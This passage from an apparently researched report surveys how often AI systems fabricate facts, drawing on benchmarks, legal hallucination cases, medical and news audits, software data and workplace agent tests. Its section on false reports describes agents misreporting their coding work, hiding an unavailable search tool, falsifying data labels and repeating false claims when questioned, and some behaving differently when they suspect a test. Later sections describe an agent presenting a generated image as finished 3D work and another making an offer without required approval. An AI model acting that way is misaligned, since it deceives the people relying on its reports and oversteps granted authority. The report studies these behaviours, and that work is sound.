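That test, AA-Omniscience, measures what models can recall without looking anything up. The original version had 6,000 questions on business, the humanities and social sciences, science and mathematics, health, law, and software. One of them, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives as an example, asks when the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given" first appeared in the work of the philosopher Paul Redding. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

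The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer has a penalty of 1. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score rose to 33 by spring 2026, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 44 in September, from GPT-6 Astra. As of December, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than these scores show.

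This is the strongest evidence that fabrication is becoming less common. However, a model can raise its net score by knowing more, by guessing less, or both. The published accuracy and net scores make it possible to work out how often three leading models were wrong:

| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
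| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | About 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | About 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 (new version) | 79% | 12% | 9% | About 57% |

Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. Fable 5.2's rate was 57%, but about one in eight of its answers was wrong overall, on questions chosen to be difficult.

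Other models guess much less. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4%, so they answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. Their net scores are still lower than Fable 5.2's, because with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it is worth answering whenever a model is more likely to be right than wrong.

### Fewer errors or more refusals

A harsher penalty can reverse the ranking. For example, an imaginary cautious model might get 50% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and decline the rest.

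| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | −29 | 32 |

This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated the harsher penalty. But it shows why there may be no single most trustworthy model. Users may prefer the model that gives more correct answers if they can easily check them, and the one that declines more often if they can't.

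A model can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reported that in September MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1%. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it presumably declined nearly all of them.

Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. A user who switched to the newer model would have seen more fabrications.

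Rates in ordinary conversation are much lower than on these tests, because most people don't ask about obscure facts such as when a philosopher coined a phrase. In late 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader check the answers using the web. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. The figures were 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5, and 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1. The per-response rate is more relevant to someone who plans to forward the whole response.

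In a more recent test, OpenAI re-ran conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't apply to normal use, because it chose conversations in which a model had already failed.

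### Answers from the web and from supplied documents

Search gives a model facts it didn't learn in training. Google's FACTS benchmark tests recall, search and the use of a supplied document separately. These accuracy figures come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* and cover models from late 2025.

| Model | Recall, no search | With search | From a supplied document |
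|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

All three models did better with search, and the one weakest at recall improved most. The three tests use different questions, so the gaps don't show exactly how much search helps. The figures also measure accuracy, which counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so subtracting them from 100% would not give a fabrication rate.

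Models add unsupported details even when working from a supplied document, which ought to be the easiest task because the answer is on the page. A summary of the supply contract might report that it requires "60 days' written notice" when the contract never mentions writing. The AI company Vectara measures how often models' summaries contain material that the original doesn't support. CodingFleet lists Vectara's 2026 rates as 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

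The ranking differs from the one for recall. Opus 4.7 had the second-best net score on AA-Omniscience in the spring, but it has the highest rate of the three models here, and the small GPT-5.4 Mini has the lowest. Knowing when to say "I don't know" is evidently a different skill from keeping to a text. CodingFleet also reports that reasoning modes make hallucination two to three times more frequent, possibly because a model that reasons at length draws more inferences and brings in more background knowledge. Even a true inference can be a mistake in a summary, because the reader will attribute it to the document.

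Systems reported to hallucinate 1%, 10% and 57% of the time could be equally good if the rates measure different things, so users need to know what each rate measures.

### When the answer cites a source

A statement with a citation may still be partly or wholly invented. Suppose an answer states that a drug reduces headaches in adults by 30% and cites a journal article. The article may not exist, may be about a different drug, or may report a 30% reduction only in women under 40, which supports only part of the claim.

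Invented sources have the same cause as invented birthdays. Citations follow a recognisable form, but the form doesn't show which combinations of author, title and year are real. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none had the right title or year. DeepSeek placed the work at Harvard in 2005. The same problem has led lawyers to cite invented cases in court filings.

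Search should prevent most invented citations, because the system can link to a page it has opened. It is less effective at preventing citations of real sources that don't support the claim. These errors take longer to detect, because a reader can find out in seconds that an article doesn't exist but has to read a real one to learn, for example, that it covers only women under 40.

Citing papers that are only loosely relevant is still a weakness of the strongest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult biology projects. Anthropic rated the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews, but also found that it overestimated how new its ideas were and kept "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance", a problem that an automated reference check could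 miss entirely.

The error rate an audit reports depends heavily on what it counts as an error. An answer might have 20 citations, of which one is invented, three are real but irrelevant, and four support only part of the claim. An auditor who checks only whether the sources exist will report an error rate of 5%. One who also rejects irrelevant sources will report 20%, and one who requires full support will report 40%. Anyone comparing the citation accuracy of two products needs to be sure that the auditors defined errors the same way.

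Some tests now disqualify work for invented facts. Artificial Analysis compares each piece of work with the source documents in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### False reports of completed work

Agents can also fabricate facts about their own work. An agent may report that it ran tests when it didn't, or that it searched the web when the search tool was broken. These false reports are especially harmful because people often rely on them to decide how much to check, and a report that all tests pass gives them a reason to stop checking.

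Newer models invent facts much less often in developers' own tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of coding work, which were 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. A rate of 65% can hardly describe ordinary use, so the test presumably concentrates on situations where misreporting is especially likely.

OpenAI did choose its tasks that way. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI gave the models a task that needed search but made the search tool unavailable, Sol failed to admit that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage deception. These comparisons are good evidence of improvement, but users can't work out from them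 how many of a model's reports are false.

In a larger test that was closer to real work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and had an AI monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged minor problems in 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra. Not all of these were false reports, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical examples. If a third of Astra's flags were for reports like these, a programmer who delegated 20 tasks a week would get about one such report each week.

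An agent may not tell the truth when asked whether it really did the work. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave both models a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But when testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them. Astra also often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rate substantial evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

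False reports are harder to detect in research because nobody knows the result in advance. Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI* that scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether AI systems that do research can communicate uncertainty about experimental results. The scientists argue that a confident wrong number from such a system is worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

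## The record in law, medicine, journalism and consulting

Lawyers, doctors, journalists and consultants usually have no equivalent of the tests a programmer can run to check an AI agent's work, so someone who knows the subject has to compare the AI's text with its source or with the patient. AI systems have done well in controlled tests in these fields, but people relying on them have also made some very public mistakes.

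### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six rulings ChatGPT had made up. When the other side challenged the rulings, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI.

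He had identified 2,334 cases by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The pace seems to be slowing. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that five or six new cases were arriving each day late last year.

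The real drop is probably smaller, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The legal data company Vaquill counted 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October. The database has since grown by 150 cases, so at least 33 of the new entries come from earlier quarters. The third-quarter total may well rise further.

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. An experiment on slightly older models gives some reason to doubt this. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models pointed to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent,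 a brief with 15 citations from GPT-5.1 has a 64% chance of including at least one bad citation. The experiment did not include the models that most people used in 2026, so Charlotin could still be right. But the decline may also have other causes, such as filers checking more or judges no longer commenting on every fake.

Most of the people caught had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 US entries as of October, Vaquill counted 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Courts often don't know which tool a lawyer used. They named one in 117 entries, most often ChatGPT, but 30 to 40 of those entries involved products sold specifically to lawyers.

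The barrister Matthew Lee has recorded 100 suspected and confirmed British cases of AI hallucinations and fake citations (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that reportedly came from an AI answer in an internet search (guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). People who search the internet can therefore rely on AI without deciding to use it.

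AI has caused problems in court beyond inventing precedents. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews and asked for the most tear-jerking victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal left the offender's sentence in place but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

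### A brief whose cases no lawyer had read

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) describes in unusual detail how invented cases get into a filing. Mike Sethi, a California immigration lawyer, signed a brief for a family seeking asylum. It cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real rulings that don't contain them. The government's lawyers did not point any of this out in their answer.

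Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two fake cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court that they were typographical errors and offered two real cases with similar names, *Udo* and *Lai*, but neither supported the claims he had cited the fake ones for. At the hearing, the judges asked Rounds whether AI had produced the errors. He denied it three times but conceded a few minutes later that it was possible.

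The firm had hired unlicensed law graduates to write the legal arguments. It told them not to use AI and to check their own citations, and the lawyers who reviewed the drafts didn't normally recheck the citations. No licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in this brief. The judges also found three invented cases in another of Sethi's briefs and two in a third, including the same "Eduardo v. Garland".

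The family won its case, but the court suspended both men from practising before it for six months and, according to Vaquill, fined them $2,500 each. The judges said the punishment was so severe because the lawyers had repeatedly misled them, and that it might have been lighter after an immediate admission.

### Who has to check

The Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, and it was careful not to punish the use of AI itself. Under the ruling, it generally doesn't matter whether the false material came from an AI tool, a junior lawyer or the lawyer who signed. The signer must have read every case cited, so this part of the checking is required even with a tool that never invents anything.

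Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, considered requiring filers to certify either that they hadn't used AI or that a person had checked the text. It decided that its existing rules were enough, as Elrod (2026) explains in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. In that case, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Elrod observed that AI now often fabricates quotations from real cases instead of inventing cases.

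One US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In Formal Opinion 512, quoted by Vaquill, the American Bar Association tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. California's state bar recently suspended one lawyer over nonexistent citations and charged two others, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. The suspended lawyer denied that AI was responsible. In Mississippi, both sides in a dispute over legal fees cited cases that AI had invented, and the judge removed all four lawyers, according to the law firm Steptoe.

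### What a count of cases leaves out

Charlotin's total can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, makes a rough estimate. It compares about 955 known US cases with some 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, which gives roughly one in 41,000. But most of those 40 million may have involved no AI, so the rate among people who used it must be higher. The 955 also includes only fakes that somebody caught and a judge wrote about. If Rounds hadn't looked up the citations before the hearing, "Eduardo v. Garland" might not be on the list.

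Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure hallucinated legal citations directly, using millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid citations, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective across the whole period, including the years before ChatGPT, and the researchers had great difficulty telling AI inventions from human mistakes.

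This doesn't prove that AI inventions are rare. An increase from 6.0% to 6.2% would be hard to detect, but it would mean 2,000 more bad citations in every million. A mistyped page number is also much less serious than a ruling that never happened. Still, the finding is useful because a lawyer deciding whether to trust AI should compare its citations with those lawyers actually produce. Charlotin, who has seen more of these cases than almost anyone, doesn't think there are that many, all things considered.

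### Legal AI against lawyers

Tests can measure how often legal AI tools make errors, which court cases can't show. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. The products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a real case that didn't support it, so most of these were not invented cases. In June, the Ninth Circuit still cited those figures as the latest independent ones it knew of, but noted that the technology was improving rapidly.

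The most recent independent comparison with practising lawyers is more favourable to AI. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, law firms supplied 200 research questions typical of their daily work. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer them without AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

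ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised legal products, at about 80%, but its sources were weaker. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, mainly where the answer depended on context or on weighing several sources. Most participants scored much lower on questions covering more than one state's law.

A few problems weaken the result slightly. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so a poor performer may be missing, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Some of the published margins are also hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the AI products won on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' wins averaged 9 points. Those figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the main results show a lead of 5 to 9 points. The lawyers also lost marks for short answers that left out some expected points, though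 a client might have preferred the shorter answers.

How well AI does compared with lawyers depends heavily on the task. In an earlier round, lawyers scored 70.1% on searching company filings over several steps, while the only AI product to attempt it scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Agents have improved greatly since then, so the size of that gap is out of date.

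AI does particularly well at explaining settled law. For a 2026 study, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them. They preferred the AI answer 75% of the time, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that they marked 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

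In a November test of 23 models on ordinary people's legal problems, the models were better at explaining the law than at directing someone to local help, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*. Fewer documents give the opening hours of a county's free legal clinic than explain contract law, and models are weak on rare facts, which is also why they invent birthdays.

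### Medicine: knowing the answer and getting it across

The legal tests gave the systems complete questions, but patients don't always know which details matter. A large trial found that this can remove most of the benefit of a model's medical knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. The participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

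When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

Users left out symptoms, so the models' replies included a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations. When a reply did include one, users often failed to pick it out from the other possibilities. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Rewording a complete medical question reduces a recent model's accuracy only slightly, but these users' messages were often incomplete.

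The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also acting out a description and weren't actually ill. But the study is strong evidence that a model's exam score shouldn't be treated as a measure of how well it will help patients.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

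A system in Kenyan clinics did better, perhaps because clinicians didn't have to decide when to consult it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. The system, built on GPT-4o, read each clinician's notes during the visit and showed a warning when it detected a likely mistake. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. The study tested the system on real patients, which is much better evidence than written cases, but OpenAI and Penda ran it, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

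AI also drafts doctors' notes from recordings of their conversations with patients. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports that clinicians examined 12,999 sentences in such notes and judged that 1.47% contained something the conversation didn't support. They classed 44% of these errors as major, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the relevant content. If errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement and an 18% chance of containing at least one major one.

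Those figures average results from several versions of the prompts and software, some much worse than others, and the researchers greatly reduced the errors by changing the prompts. Doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves, so the error rate alone doesn't show that AI notes are worse. A doctor who signs the note soon after the visit is well placed to notice an invented symptom, but will find it harder to notice that a real one is missing.

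### News answers and newsrooms

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest audit of how AI systems answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

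Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of the answers, sources were missing, were misleading or didn't support the claim. Major factual errors, including invented details and outdated facts, appeared in 20%. Some systems still named Francis as the pope after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other system.

An accurate answer could still count towards the 45% if it attributed a fact to the wrong broadcaster, so the figure is not the share of answers that were false. The assessors also worked for organisations whose journalism the systems used, often without paying for it, and they knew which system had written each answer. But a 20% failure rate for accuracy is high for simple questions about current events, given that the systems could search the web.

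The audit used the free versions of the products in May and June 2025, so its exact figures are out of date. An earlier BBC round found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the new audit. That is a considerable improvement in about six months, although the two rounds didn't use exactly the same questions.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer reading list from an outside supplier in which ten of the fifteen books didn't exist. The freelance writer had used AI and hadn't checked the titles. Neither the supplier nor the newspaper caught the fake books before publication, though an editor could have found them with a quick search.

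### Reports that governments paid for

Consultants were among the first professionals to show large gains from AI in an experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the tasks suited GPT-4, consultants using it finished 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On a task the researchers designed for GPT-4 to get wrong, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Today's models could probably do that task, but users still can't easily tell in advance which tasks a model will get wrong.

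An Australian government department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Soon after the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He then found references to other nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The department said that the report's findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

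A month later, a Canadian news site, *The Independent*, found at least four false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador for nearly C$1.6 million. One credited researchers with a paper they had never written. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations.

Two reports are too few to estimate an error rate from, since governments buy thousands and few readers look up the footnotes. Both also came to light because they contained the kind of error outsiders can prove most easily. A badly reasoned recommendation or a misread table would not leave such clear evidence, and only someone with the consultants' working papers could trace its source.

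## The record in software, office work and customer service

Programmers can test code, and support managers can see whether a customer's problem was solved. If AI does best where errors are easy to detect, as Frey argues, software and customer service should have better records than law or consulting. Some office work is also easy to check, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, but it's harder to check whether a colleague should have received the spreadsheet.

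### AI-written code in real projects

AI-written code can pass a project's tests and still not be ready to use. In 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. Programmers who reviewed the code found none of it ready to add to the projects. Some of it lacked documentation or new tests, and some would have been hard to maintain. Newer models write much better code, but passing the tests still shows only that a program works in the cases the tests cover.

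The largest survey of what happens after code is merged is the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), from Google's DORA research group. It drew on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA measures how quickly changes reach users, which it calls throughput, and how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs, which it calls instability. In 2024, teams that used more AI had lower throughput. In 2025, they had higher throughput but still more instability, according to RedMonk (2025).

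The people who used more AI also reported better code quality. This could be true despite the instability, because well-written pieces of code can still fail when combined with the rest of a system. Respondents may also overrate code that AI helped them write. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, since a team under pressure to ship quickly might both use more AI and break more things. DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier that makes well-run organisations better and badly run ones worse.

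Data from companies' own systems avoid the problem of self-reporting. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* summarises its analysis of teams that use AI heavily. Their developers merged 98% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews first. Bugs per developer rose by 9%, and review time per request rose by 91%. If these figures describe the same teams, there were about 45% fewer bugs for each merged request. Reviewers evidently struggled to keep pace, and Faros found that the companies as a whole did not deliver software faster or more reliably.

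In late 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, got a less favourable result from 470 open-source pull requests, finding 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. But CodeRabbit counted whatever its own product flagged, before the programmers had fixed anything, while Faros counted bugs that teams recorded. Both results would make sense if AI-written code needs more correction and reviewers catch much of what is wrong. Both companies sell products for managing this problem, so independent data would be welcome.

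There is less evidence on how often teams undo AI-written changes. The analytics company GitClear found that from 2020 to 2024, programmers rewrote or deleted a growing share of new code within two weeks, but it couldn't tell which lines AI had written.

Some alarming figures from this year deserve little weight. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, says a newer DORA report on return on investment found 242% more incidents per pull request and nearly 60% more incidents per month. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by about half, yet the post says output rose. It also mentions that the share of changes that fail rose from 5% to 6%, which is much closer to what the 2025 survey would suggest.

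So the record in software only partly supports the idea that AI is dependable where work is easy to test. Developers can test a change to one function in seconds, but it is much harder to test whether the whole system still works after hundreds of such changes, which is where the survey found problems.

### Documents that experts prefer

OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval to compare models with professionals on office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2026). People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks to represent their own jobs, which cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client. The model receives the client's request and a price list, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and produce a spreadsheet.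 The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

An expert in the field then sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional, and picks the better one or declares a tie. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives these shares of wins and ties:

| Model | Wins or ties against a professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
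| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Ties count as successes for both sides, so two equally good workers would each score a little above 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro, which led in February with 74%, tied on 14% of the tasks. With that many ties, two equal workers would each score 57%. The best models are therefore well ahead of the professionals on this test, although OpenAI designed it and its model has the top score.

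A win means that an expert preferred the model's work, not that the work was correct or ready to send. A grader might choose the better-looking of two price quotes without recalculating the prices, and both could be wrong. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that little is known about how the graders compare the files, or whether they judge as a paying customer would. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that, in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the comparisons when the output was a PowerPoint presentation but only 14% when it was plain text. This gap suggests that formatting may have influenced the graders, since plain text leaves little room for it, although the text tasks may simply have been harder for the model.

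The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. If a firm used GPT-5.5 for 100 such tasks, about 15 results would be worse than a professional's, and these could be anything from slightly less thorough to bad enough to lose the firm a client.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do on the online marketplace Upwork. They include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. One of the longest, at 60 hours, was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features.

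The AI agent receives the client's brief and the original files. Three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The developers report that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. This is limited evidence of reliable judgment, because nearly every project failed at first, and reviewers can agree on obvious failures while still disagreeing about close calls.

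When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The most common faults were amateurish quality, in 46% of the failures, and missing or unfinished parts, in 36%. In the latest results, from July 2026, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best score had risen sixfold in less than a year, and newer models have come out since. But even the best agent still failed on most projects, and some failures were misleading. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of the finished room that it had made separately with an image generator, so a client who looked only at the picture would not have seen the 3D model's flaws.

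An AI judge the Center built to replace the human reviewers gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the real figure. The judge could have noticed that the bathroom picture was fake only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking around, which is the kind of work these agents are bad at.

### How one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval's tasks but on only 6% of the index's projects. In both tests, people compare the model's work with a professional's, so the gap needs explaining.

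| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Experts wrote them for the test | Freelancers sold the original work |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

In the July results, models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, and perhaps slightly better. This counts against project length as an explanation for the failures, though Brand and Burnham gave it as one of their reasons in February. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

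The kind of output probably matters most. A model can write a report directly as text, but to redesign a ring it has to operate 3D software and judge the result by eye. The test conditions at first made this harder, because agents had an hour per project and few installed programs, and Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers they used. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety installed more than 30 professional programs, allowed up to 24 hours, and had a second agent criticise each draft. Scores were still low, so a poor setup explains only part of the gap.

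Messy files can also lower a score. Brand and Burnham describe a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks of about two hours. The agent has to find what it needs in folders full of duplicates and papers from unrelated projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, 30%. But the developers had revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty came from the clutter.

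Neither GDPval nor the index can show what share of office work AI can do, because their instructions contain everything the worker needs and the model delivers its work without asking questions or having to respond to objections. The 85% is some reason to trust AI to write a well-defined document, but most jobs also involve working out what colleagues want and what they will allow.

### A working day with simulated colleagues

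In November, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents doing otherwise easy work know whose approval they need, what they may tell a customer, and when to wait. It put them into simulated companies for a day, in 60 occupations. Each agent starts with an inbox, a calendar, and the handbook and files that any new employee would get. Other models play its colleagues, who have their own goals and authority and may press for things they shouldn't have.

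In one of the 100 tasks, the agent acts as the programming director of a TV station, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. It has to update the listings, tell everyone affected, and deal with an advertiser who had bought time during the show. It may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right on one of three attempts. On the other two it rebuilt the schedule but offered the slot without approval, and on one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer.

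An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, of which there are five or six on average. These are the results for a selection of models, each at the highest reasoning setting tested:

| Model | Passed on a single attempt | At least once in three | All three times |
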